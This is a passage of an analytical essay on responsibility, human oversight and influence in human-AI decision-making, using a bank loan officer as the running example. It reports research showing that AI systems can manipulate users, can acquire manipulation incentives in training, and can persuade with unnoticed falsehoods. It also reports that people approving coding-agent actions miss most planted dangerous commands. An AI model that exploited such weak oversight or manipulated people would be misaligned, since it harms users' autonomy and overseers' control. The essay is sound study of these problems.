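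Douer and Meyer's rational operator would never decide by coin toss if she had better information. But they also suggest estimating shares from records of what real people did, which don't show why someone agreed with a recommendation or departed from it. To distinguish the two officers with 29 percent, we would need to know what each would have done if the screen had shown something else.

### Effects that pass through the person

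*Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) uses counterfactuals of this kind to work out how much of an AI recommendation's effect comes through the person who reacts to it. In its main example, an AI system recommends treatments for an intensive care patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and a clinician can override the recommendations.

In a hypothetical example, treatments C and E each cure 40 percent of patients, and D cures 90 percent. The clinician never overrides C but always replaces E with D. If the AI had recommended E instead of C, the cure rate would have been 90 percent instead of 40, but only because the recommendation would have made the clinician step in. Someone reviewing the case might conclude that the AI should have recommended E, even though E is no better than C.

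We can separate the two routes by changing one at a time. If the AI still recommends C but the clinician acts as she would have after seeing E, she prescribes D and the gain is still 50 points. If the AI recommends E instead but she lets the recommendation stand, as she did with C, the gain is 0. All 50 points therefore pass through the clinician. A lending model could help an applicant in a similar way by giving him a score so absurd that the officer opens his file.

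This example doesn't make the clinician look good either. D was available when the AI recommended C, so she could have gained the same 50 points by overriding C. The same 50 points depended on both the AI and her, so adding the two amounts would count them twice.

With a single decision, the calculation uses what Pearl called a path-specific effect. Researchers draw the variables as points, with arrows from causes to effects, and let a change travel along only some of the arrows. (Some researchers have also used this idea to design training objectives that exclude a system's influence on people.) The calculation is more complicated for sepsis patients, who need a series of decisions. A clinician might ignore the recommendations and take over whenever the patient's condition is critical. A different treatment in the morning may then change the patient's condition by the afternoon, and so change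 whether she takes over. One natural way to define the path-specific effect blocks the arrow from the morning's treatment to the patient's condition, so the effect through her is always 0. Leaving that arrow open can produce a positive effect through a clinician who never overrides anything.

Triantafyllou and colleagues avoid both problems. They first work out what the clinician would have done at every step if the AI had recommended E and events had unfolded from there. Then they return to what really happened, keep all the AI's actual recommendations, and replace the clinician's actions with the ones they worked out. The resulting change in the outcome is the clinician-specific effect.

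Researchers tested this in a simulation, with a computed policy in place of a human clinician. At each of up to 20 rounds, the AI recommended one of eight treatments and the clinician accepted or replaced it. In the runs that ended badly, the researchers looked for single actions by the AI or the clinician that, if changed, would very probably have prevented the bad outcome. Even when the clinician's trust in the AI was fairly high, nearly 40 percent of such changes to the AI's recommendations worked mostly through the clinician. The clinician-specific effect fell as trust rose, and reached 0 when the clinician accepted every recommendation. The path-specific measure was still positive then, which makes no sense for a clinician who never intervenes.

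All of this requires an assumption about individual patients, such as whether E would have cured someone whom C failed to cure. We know only that each treatment cures 40 percent of patients. If both cure the same people, E would have cured none of the patients C failed to cure. If they cure entirely different people, E would have cured two thirds of them. A trial can't settle this, because each patient gets only one treatment and we never see what the other would have done.

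Triantafyllou and colleagues assume noise monotonicity, which means roughly that the hidden factors that make one patient more likely to recover than another put patients in the same order under every treatment. In the example, E would then have cured none of the patients whom C did not cure, while D would have cured 50 of every 60. When a variable has more than two possible values, such as the eight treatments, the researchers also have to order the values. In a test on a different simulation, where they knew the true causal model, choosing the wrong order sometimes led to large errors. The sepsis results stayed much the same under five randomly chosen orders, which is encouraging, but a real hospital would have no way to check which order was right.

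### What each party should have known

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, add a standard for what each party could be expected to know. They consider systems in which an AI decides the cases it is confident about and flags the rest for a human. They call an error inevitable if a human working without the AI would also have made it, and avoidable otherwise. They assign responsibility for avoidable errors, and for inevitable errors that the AI didn't flag, to the AI and whoever designed the flagging mechanism. They assign responsibility for inevitable errors that the AI did flag to the human who made the decision.

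Surprisingly, Qi and colleagues hold the AI and its designers responsible for unflagged inevitable errors, because they think a responsible system should always consider whether asking a human might help. But the human would have made the same mistake, so by the but-for test the missing flag didn't matter. Holding them responsible is a lot like blaming a driver who runs a red light for hitting someone she could not have avoided even by stopping. She did something wrong, but it's less clear that she is to blame for the injury.

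They tried this on chest X-rays, with one neural network as the AI and a stronger one standing in for the doctor. The combined system made 73 avoidable errors, 83 inevitable ones without a flag, and 2 inevitable ones with a flag. They therefore assign responsibility for 156 of the 158 errors to the AI and the designers, and the stand-in doctor would have made more than half of the 158 errors too. If the rule for unflagged inevitable errors is wrong, most of the responsibility they assign is wrong too.

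The paper's rules for humans also look doubtful. Under them, a doctor is responsible for a mistake on a flagged case if she would have made it without the AI, even if the image was too hard for her. That makes sense as a rule about answerability, since someone has to explain the diagnosis to the patient, but it isn't a reason to blame her. A doctor might also make a mistake only because she saw the AI's reading and barely looked at the image herself. Under the paper's definitions this error is avoidable, so she has no responsibility for it.

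Qi and colleagues also measure the blameworthiness of choosing to use such a system. They take the increase in the probability of a bad outcome compared with some alternative, and count a decrease as 0. Unlike Chockler and Halpern, they consider what else someone could have done, so the result depends on which alternative they pick. Suppose that loan officers working alone wrongly refuse 12 in every 100 good applicants, and that officers with the lending model refuse 10. Compared with leaving officers to work alone, using the model gives the bank a blameworthiness of 0. But if the bank could have reduced wrongful refusals to 6 in 100 by having the model tested by district, its blameworthiness is 4 percentage points.

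The formula then reduces the number if the system saves money or effort. A bank that cut its costs would be less blameworthy for the same extra refusals, which is hard to accept from the applicants' point of view. Savings can justify a small risk when the people exposed to it also benefit, for example through cheaper loans, but the formula treats this the same as a case where the bank keeps the money.

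### Using the numbers to assign blame

An officer who signs every recommendation has a degree of responsibility of 1 for each refusal, because each one needed her signature. Her share on Douer and Meyer's measure is 0. Both figures are correct, but neither measures blame, although lawyers for the applicant and the officer would presumably each quote the one that helped their client.

The 0 supports her excuse if the bank left her no time to read the files, but it is evidence of neglect if she had the time. The measure is the same in both cases because it records only what she did, not what she could have done.

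A degree of responsibility near 0 doesn't show that someone is innocent, either. The prejudiced officer whose overrides the software silently reversed has a degree of 0 for the refusal, because her decision had no effect on it.

The numbers are more useful for checking claims that someone had control. If a bank says that its officers make the final decision, but their decisions over a year match the model's recommendations 99.9 percent of the time, the bank should explain why. The model might be very good, or the officers might have no time to read the files. The bank could find out by slipping in some files with deliberately wrong recommendations and counting how many the officers catch.

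## When does checking an AI system's output amount to control?

Suppose a bank tests its loan officer by planting twenty files with wrong AI recommendations, and she catches two. She may be careless, or she may be trying hard but lack something she needs. Checking a system's output gives a reviewer control over the outcome only if she has information that the system lacks, enough time, the skill to judge what she sees, the authority to refuse, and a realistic chance of noticing an error.

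### What the loan officer has and lacks

A reviewer who sees only what the model saw can do little more than repeat its calculation. In a lending scenario in *AI and Human Oversight* (2025), a loan officer adds facts such as a recent job change or a temporary hardship. *Man and machine* (2026) reviews studies of courts in which some judges outperformed an algorithm's recommendations. When researchers gave a model additional information, it got better at predicting these judges' decisions, but worse at predicting those of judges who did worse than the algorithm. The better judges were probably using facts that the algorithm left out. The loan officer can do the same if she is free to phone applicants, but not if she has only the score and the data behind it.

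She also needs time, and ninety seconds per file is very little. The effort of disagreeing matters too. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people checked suggested labels for data and were less likely to correct wrong ones when doing so took extra work. The bank makes agreeing easier than disagreeing if signing a refusal takes one click and overriding it takes a written justification.

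Skill helps people check AI output, at least in medicine. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulated breast-imaging study, the odds of automation bias (accepting a machine's output without enough checking) were about a tenth as high for the more experienced of two groups of radiology residents. The study had only 20 residents, so the true effect could be much smaller. Loan officers may not have a comparable skill. According to *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), most overrides by lenders are no better than random or favour groups that are already advantaged. Encouraging loan officers to override more often could therefore make a bank's decisions worse.

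The officer has the authority to refuse a recommendation but not to suspend the model. The person in charge in the scenario from *AI and Human Oversight* has much more power, because they can also pause the system if it turns out to be biased.

The loan officer's biggest problem is noticing the error. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, audited about 80,000 personal loans from a US lending platform and found that its model overestimated the risk of lending to women and underestimated the risk of lending to Black borrowers. They could see this because they had the profits on thousands of loans to compare. Nobody could have found it by reading one application. The officer also never learns whether the people she refused would have repaid, so years of experience won't teach her that the scores from one district are too low.

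So the officer has control to the extent that she can make an exception for an applicant whose file contains something unusual, but she has almost none over the error that affects the whole district.

### Experiments with wrong advice

Researchers usually study automation bias in the same way as our bank, by mixing wrong advice with right advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from summer 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT, and about 70 percent did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

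The physicians with error-free advice put the correct diagnosis first in 90.5 percent of cases. Those given bad advice on three of their six cases did so in 76.1 percent. The second figure understates the damage from bad advice because it includes the three cases with good advice. If both groups did equally well with good advice, the second group's accuracy on the other three cases was only about 62 percent.

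Both groups had AI advice, so the trial didn't measure how they would have done alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review article on medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that compared their accuracy with and without AI advice. Correct advice made them far more accurate than they were without any, and wrong advice made them less accurate.

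*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent. A real product would presumably be wrong less often, which would reduce the total harm but might make each error harder to spot.

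Other experiments have found much smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above 25 percent, and then saw an AI's estimate. They switched to agree with the AI in 67 of 560 assessments. The switch was right 29 times and wrong 38 times, which gives an automation bias rate of about 7 percent. Time pressure made these mistakes larger but not more frequent. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public on an identification task. The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 percent of trials and the public in 9 percent, and both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice.

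The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but the pathologists and the cadets had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice, and that may have protected them. If so, the bank could have its officer record her own view of a file before she sees the recommendation. This would take longer, and it wouldn't help her catch an error that isn't visible in the file.

Whether a study finds automation bias also depends on its participants. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The bias was much weaker when experts did their own work. The physicians in Pakistan are a reason not to rely too much on this difference, since diagnosis is their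 job.

### Warnings and explanations

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports the experiment closest to the bank's case, with 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany. For the lending half, members of the public first received play money, invested it at a profit, and decided how much to pay back. The bankers then chose which person to lend to in each of 12 pairs, and earned more if they picked someone who had paid back a lot.

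Some of the professionals decided alone. Others got advice from either a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality and strongly favoured men, or a "fair" AI that ignored both. The researchers told the people with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how each characteristic counted for or against an applicant.

Despite the warning and the explanation, the professionals followed the generic AI as often as the fair one. Gaudeul and colleagues report in a conference abstract that they followed the AI's advice in 55 percent of cases. This doesn't show blind obedience, because a person who ignored the advice would still agree with it about half the time when choosing between two applicants. But their disagreements weren't concentrated where the advice was bad. People with the fair AI also overrode it to suit their own preferences, so it reduced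 gender bias but left nationality bias in place. A count of overrides, like Douer and Meyer's share, is therefore a poor measure of control because it ignores whether people depart from the advice in the right cases.

Explanations don't reliably help elsewhere either. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that they sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. A designer can instead have the system withhold a prediction when it is uncertain. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), a study with clinicians, this reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased false negatives. Withholding predictions also depends on the model being uncertain when it is likely to be wrong, and a lending model can be confidently wrong about a district.

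### Approving what a coding agent does

Coding agents provide the best field data on approval because they ask for it so often. They may need to run commands, install packages or read files on the developer's computer, and under many default settings they stop each time and wait for permission.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the coding agent approve 97 percent of its permission requests. That could be sensible if nearly all the commands are harmless. But the same users reject 39 percent of the agent's plans, so they do object when they have something meaningful to assess. Users can easily compare a plan with what they wanted, but often can't do the same with a single command. In 25 percent of sessions, the permission prompts are bypassed from the start.

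Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published these numbers to justify replacing the requests with an automatic check. Testers in an artificial environment also have little to lose, and the decline may be partly a selection effect, since people who click quickly get through more requests. Even so, 13.6 percent is very low for commands chosen to be obviously dangerous.

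Experienced users supervise AI agents differently from new ones. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic's interpretation is that they have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. This is plausible, but the most common reasons for interrupting were to supply missing context or corrections (32 percent) and because the agent was slow or doing too much (17 percent). People who interrupt for these reasons are paying attention to the work, but it is less clear whether they would spot a harmful command.

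A developer can also review an agent's code carefully but approve its actions carelessly. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 percent still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. An action can do harm that never appears in the code, for example by exposing a password. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. The survey can't explain this, though perhaps heavy users both hear about more incidents and approve more actions. Still, the finding doesn't support the expectation that awareness of a risk makes people more cautious.

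Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. They found that how closely people examined requests depended on trust, time pressure and the importance of the task. They warn designers against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since they may only reflect fatigue. They also cite a simulation in which 113 people supervised agents for a day and explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

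When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them grant agents more autonomy, more than half of the answers called for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible. Reversibility matters especially here, because a reviewer who can undo an action doesn't have to notice the problem before it happens. The bank could similarly keep refused files open for a month and let applicants ask for a second look.

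### Meaningful human control

If approving each action gives so little control, perhaps we should look for control elsewhere. In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed an account of "meaningful human control" for autonomous systems, including weapons. Their account builds on Fischer and Ravizza's idea of control as responsiveness to reasons, and it sets two conditions, neither of which requires a person to approve every action.

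Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings. To test this at the bank, we ask whether the decision would change if the reasons did. The bank has a reason to lend to people who will repay. But in the neglected district, an applicant's likelihood of repaying has too little effect on the score, so the model fails the condition there. An officer who often caught these cases would bring the whole arrangement closer to meeting it. A model that the developer had tested and corrected by district might meet it without an officer.

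The main objection to the tracking condition is that it depends heavily on which reasons count as "relevant". Suppose the bank's managers want to avoid the district because small loans there earn little. A model that refuses everyone who lives there responds very well to the managers' reasons. To rule this out, we have to say that those reasons don't count and that the applicants' interest in a fair hearing does. That may be correct, but it needs a separate moral argument that the tracking condition can't provide.

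The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects. In the bank's case, an engineer at the developer may know about the thin records but not how the bank uses the score. The officer sees who gets refused but doesn't know why the scores are low, and her manager knows the quota. Each knows only part of this, so the condition is probably not met.

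Critics object that some outcomes come from people and machines interacting and can't be traced to any one person. The refusals are a fair example, because they depended on the thin records, the cutoff and the hurried officer together. A defender can answer that the bank should then appoint someone who understands the whole arrangement. But that person might have no power to change it, and would then be convenient to blame.

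### Moral crumple zones

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this position. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest human may absorb the blame for a failure she had little control over, which protects the system and the organisations behind it.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened to let off pressure and stuck open, letting cooling water escape for more than two hours. The light on the control panel went out when the valve received the signal to close, whether or not it had closed. More than a hundred alarms sounded in the first few minutes. The operators thought the system had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted.

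Early accounts of the Three Mile Island accident blamed operator error. A presidential commission agreed that the operators' actions had turned a minor incident into a serious accident, but it also criticised their training, their written procedures and the design of the control room. Operators at another plant had made a similar mistake 18 months earlier. Engineers at the reactor's manufacturer knew about it, but their warning never reached Three Mile Island.

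The operators had the authority to act and considerable skill, but the panel gave them wrong information about the one fact that mattered. The loan officer is in much the same position when a low score looks like evidence about the applicant but actually reflects a gap in the records. She signs the refusal, so her name is in the file. *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025), a study of consumer lending, cites critics who say that companies sometimes include a person in an automated process so that liability can fall on her. Experiments can test whether the public actually blames the nearest human.

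### Judgements that nobody owns

Sometimes we can't say which part of a judgement was the person's. Suppose a chatbot helps the officer write her refusal letters and suggests "unstable income" as the reason. She looks through the file, finds two changes of job, and agrees. The letter is in her words, but she might never have thought of this reason on her own.

A person may write every sentence while the system shapes the central idea, or the system may write most of the text while following the person's plan. Ye (2026), in *When No One Owns the Judgment*, calls this "contribution dissolution". Ye thinks that records of who contributed what, such as those that Kim and colleagues produce, are useful evidence but don't settle who is accountable. For Ye, it matters more whether somebody understands the judgement, endorses it, can defend it when challenged, and will correct it if it proves wrong.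 If nobody does, Ye calls it an "unowned judgment".

Ye's main example is peer review, in which researchers assess one another's papers. On Ye's view, using a model to polish a review you worked out yourself is harmless. Even a criticism the model came up with can be acceptable, provided you have assessed it and can defend it, but submitting an objection you can't explain is wrong. In 2026, the machine learning conference ICML used hidden prompts to find reviewers who had broken a ban on AI, and rejected hundreds of submissions as a result. Ye points out that detecting a model's involvement does little to show whether the reviewer could have defended the review.

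Ye proposes "ownership checkpoints", which are decisions for which someone must be able to give the reasons and take responsibility for correction. At the bank, the officer might have to explain each refusal in her own words before it goes out. This is a position paper, and nobody has yet tested whether such checkpoints work. People are good at finding reasons for conclusions they have already accepted, and an officer who has accepted a refusal could cite two changes of job to justify it. A checkpoint could also make the crumple zone worse, by having a rushed officer say she understood and endorsed a decision she had no time to consider. Ye also allows an institution to own a judgement, which suits the bank better. The officer can own her reading of a file, while the bank owns the cutoff and the pattern of refusals.

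### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. Adding a person who only signs off on the decisions does not necessarily avoid this restriction. In a case about the German credit agency Schufa, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Züger and colleagues conclude that a process in which a person merely accepts the system's recommendation still counts as automated.

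Article 14 of the AI Act goes further and says what human oversight should look like for high-risk systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness. The provider, normally the developer, must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be in a position to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and detect when it malfunctions
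- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- stop the system safely

Article 26 adds that deployers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them support.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law has postponed the rules for high-risk systems, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover.

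Critics usually say that the article assumes a capacity that reviewers often lack. Züger and colleagues report that stress, fatigue, workload and conflicting goals rarely receive enough attention in these rules. The European Commission's own EU Policy Lab (2025) similarly concludes from the experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The duty to keep people aware of automation bias looks especially weak, since wrong advice still misled the physicians in Pakistan, who had just had 20 hours of training on AI.

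Article 14 requires providers to make effective oversight possible, so having a human reviewer isn't necessarily enough. The Act also has separate rules on data quality and accuracy. A developer whose interface hides how thin the records are would arguably be in breach, however diligent the officer was. But Article 14 sets no minimum for how many errors an overseer should catch or how long she should have for each file, though a regulator could perhaps count time as part of the support that deployers owe. Our bank could give its officer a course, a manual and an override button, and claim to comply while she misses eighteen out of twenty wrong recommendations.

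## How far do AI systems shape what people choose?

Suppose the loan officer has the time, skill and information to check a recommendation properly. The bank's software can still influence her decision, because it affects what she believes about the applicant and which options occur to her. It could do this in four ways:

- It could give her reasons. The screen shows that the applicant missed two payments last spring, and she can look this up and decide how much it matters.
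- It could frame or select her options. The screen shows low scores in red and has buttons for "approve" and "refuse", but none for a smaller loan.
- It could make her dependent on it. After a year of scores, she no longer trusts her own reading of a file.
- It could manipulate her, which means exploiting weaknesses in her judgement instead of offering reasons that she can assess. For example, it might tell officers who hate to stand out that nobody else would approve this applicant.

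One message can do several of these at once. A list of true facts about an applicant gives reasons but also leaves out other facts.

Philosophers disagree about where manipulation begins. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, discusses a model that places it between rational persuasion and coercion. But dressing up for a job interview is neither of those, and it doesn't look like manipulation either. A more influential view holds that manipulation is always hidden from its target. Klenk points out that this view has to specify what is hidden. If it is the source of the message, all unlabelled AI writing that influences anyone would count as manipulation. The view may also be too narrow, because it excludes open pressure that works through shame. Klenk imagines a digital health assistant that looks at a user's purchases and outputs "You should be ashamed of yourself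 for ordering that meal".

### Manipulation that nobody planned

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes four features that definitions of manipulation draw on (incentive, intent, covertness and harm) but doesn't settle on one definition. A system has an incentive to influence people in some way if doing so would increase its reward in training. It has intent, in the paper's sense, if we can understand it as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective, whether or not it has a mind. Its influence is covert to the extent that people are unaware of how it is trying to change them. On one account, the influence is harmful if they would have been better off without it.

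A system can have an incentive to manipulate people even if nobody wants it to. Suppose engineers train a video service's recommender to maximise viewing time. The videos it recommends affect a viewer's habits, and those habits affect how long he watches tomorrow, so choosing this objective is enough to give the system an incentive to change his habits. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a recommender steers people into a long video series, which they keep watching because they have already put so much time into it. A system that optimises over many recommendations has more scope to change habits, because a single video can't get anyone addicted.

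Language models can also learn to manipulate by imitation, since the internet text they train on includes manipulative writing.

An incentive to manipulate doesn't prove that manipulation occurs. The system may have had too little data or training to act on the incentive, and a system without one could manipulate someone by chance. A test for intent would help distinguish chance from a pattern. One such test is to check whether a system adapts when its actions have different effects. Suppose the bank taught its officers to ignore messages about what their colleagues would do. If the software then switched to another kind of pressure that worked, it would appear to be planning. Carroll and colleagues stress that designers remain responsible for their systems' safety even if the systems have intent in this sense.

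Covertness and harm are hard to measure too. People may be wrong about whether a system influenced them, and asking can prompt them to say yes. To measure harm, we need to know how people would have changed without the system. If we instead count any change from how they were at the start as harm, a news service that taught them something would count as harmful.

### Writing with an opinionated assistant

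Autocomplete can influence people through the options it presents. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 1,506 Americans wrote a short post about whether social media is good for society. One group wrote alone. The other two saw suggestions from GPT-3, an early language model, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue that social media is good for one group and bad for the other. Based on independent judges' labels for each sentence, people with the pro-social-media assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction.

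Laziness could explain the assistant's influence, since accepting a suggestion is easier than writing a sentence, and the assistant had more influence on people who finished quickly. But it also influenced those who spent four to six minutes on a post of about five sentences, and on average people wrote 63 percent of their sentences without accepting any suggestions.

Their opinions shifted too. In a survey after the task, 45 percent of the people with the positive assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35 percent of the control group. The effects were 0.22 standard deviations for the positive assistant and 0.19 for the critical one, sizes that researchers usually call small. Even among people whose own view the assistant contradicted, only 30 percent noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced, and about 20 percent thought it had affected their argument.

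*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) followed this up with two experiments on 2,582 people, using topics that included the death penalty and voting rights for felons. The work appeared in *Science Advances* in March 2026, according to beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*. Participants' attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, and most participants were unaware of its bias. According to a news summary, Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, the shift was about half a point on a five-point scale and occurred even when people didn't accept the suggested text.

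Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that warning people about the bias in the AI's suggestions, before or after they wrote, did not prevent their attitudes from shifting. The suggestions also had more effect than ready-made arguments given to people to read. The researchers attribute this to people writing the biased view themselves, since arguing for a view can change what you think.

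*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests another explanation. The writers in that study accepted only ideas they agreed with, but they could evaluate only the ideas the assistant presented. The study can't establish cause and effect, but if this explanation is right, a person can judge every suggestion sensibly and still end up with a lopsided view. This would also apply to the officer who accepted "unstable income" as a reason for a refusal but never looked for reasons to approve.

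More specific warnings may work better. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people ask for advice from a language model that was pursuing a harmful objective they didn't know about. For some of them, the interface labelled manipulative tactics in the model's replies, such as flattery, and explained what hidden incentive they might serve. The beliefs of people who saw the labels moved 78 percent less towards the model's objective than those of people who didn't. But the researchers built the manipulative adviser themselves, so they knew roughly what their interface should look for, whereas possibly nobody knows about a slant that a system acquired by accident in training.

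### AI against champion debaters

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a UK policy on a scale from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI or human persuader, typically 14 minutes long, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

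The human persuaders included the top tenth of 1,154 competitors in an online persuasion tournament, 56 elite debaters (four of them world champions), and 19 professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm. People in all three groups could win prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Increase in agreement over the control group (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
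| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Then 43 of the debaters spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their effect in the next experiment was 9.7 points, still 4.1 points less than the AI's.

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups, the average number of checkable claims per conversation explained about 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness. The average number of accurate claims explained about 75 percent. People were also very bad at noticing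 falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated with how strongly people felt their partner had made things up.

The AI systems were instructed to persuade by providing information, which sounds like giving reasons, but it is unclear why more claims persuade people more. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that each claim may add a little, that a longer list is more likely to include an argument that matters to a particular person, or that people treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. They couldn't determine from their data which explanation is right. If people are responding only to the number, the AI is benefiting from a weakness in their judgement, and I think that is closer to manipulation than to giving reasons.

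In the fourth experiment, 2,888 people could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by about 7 pence over the control group, and the AI increased it by about 21 pence.

These effects mostly faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the policies again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months. So a single conversation has little lasting effect, but many people talk to chatbots every day, and we don't know whether repeated conversations sustain the effect or add to it. The 2023 co-writing experiment doesn't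 help here, because Jakesch and colleagues surveyed people in the same session.

The comparison with humans is also limited because the persuaders and their targets were strangers who communicated only by text. People may listen more to a friend, a doctor or a manager they already trust. We know even less about co-writing. Jakesch and colleagues compared the assistant with no assistant, so we can't say whether a human co-writer with strong opinions would have had the same effect.

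### Advice about right and wrong

People also ask chatbots for moral advice. Krügel and colleagues found in 2023 that ChatGPT's advice on whether to sacrifice one life to save five influenced people's moral judgements, and that people underestimated how much. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a newer study by Landes, Francis and Everett, *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, as evidence that AI can change people's moral stance. The title suggests that this influence has limits.

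An AI's answer can influence people even when it comes with no reasons. In an experiment from *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw the answer of an AI that, unknown to them, was biased. They changed their answer about a third of the time when the AI disagreed with them, compared with 0.3 percent when it agreed. Moral questions may be similar in that people often can't check their answers against anything.

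### What people hand over to a chatbot

In the persuasion and co-writing experiments, the researchers instructed the AI to take a side. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked at ordinary use instead. They analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, during one week in December 2025. (Two of the four researchers list Anthropic as their employer.)

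One group of researchers calls a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. A chat transcript rarely shows what someone really values, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. A conversation could distort beliefs if, for example, the chatbot confirmed a user's delusion. It could distort value judgements if the user left moral questions to the chatbot, and actions if she let it make personal decisions or write messages for her.

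One language model removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated each kind of distortion in each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. Its ratings were within one level of a human's in more than 95 percent of test cases. This standard is lenient, since a rater who marked everything "mild" would fail it only on the severe cases.

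Severe potential to distort beliefs was the most common of the three, appearing in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. The other two each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 percent of those about software development.

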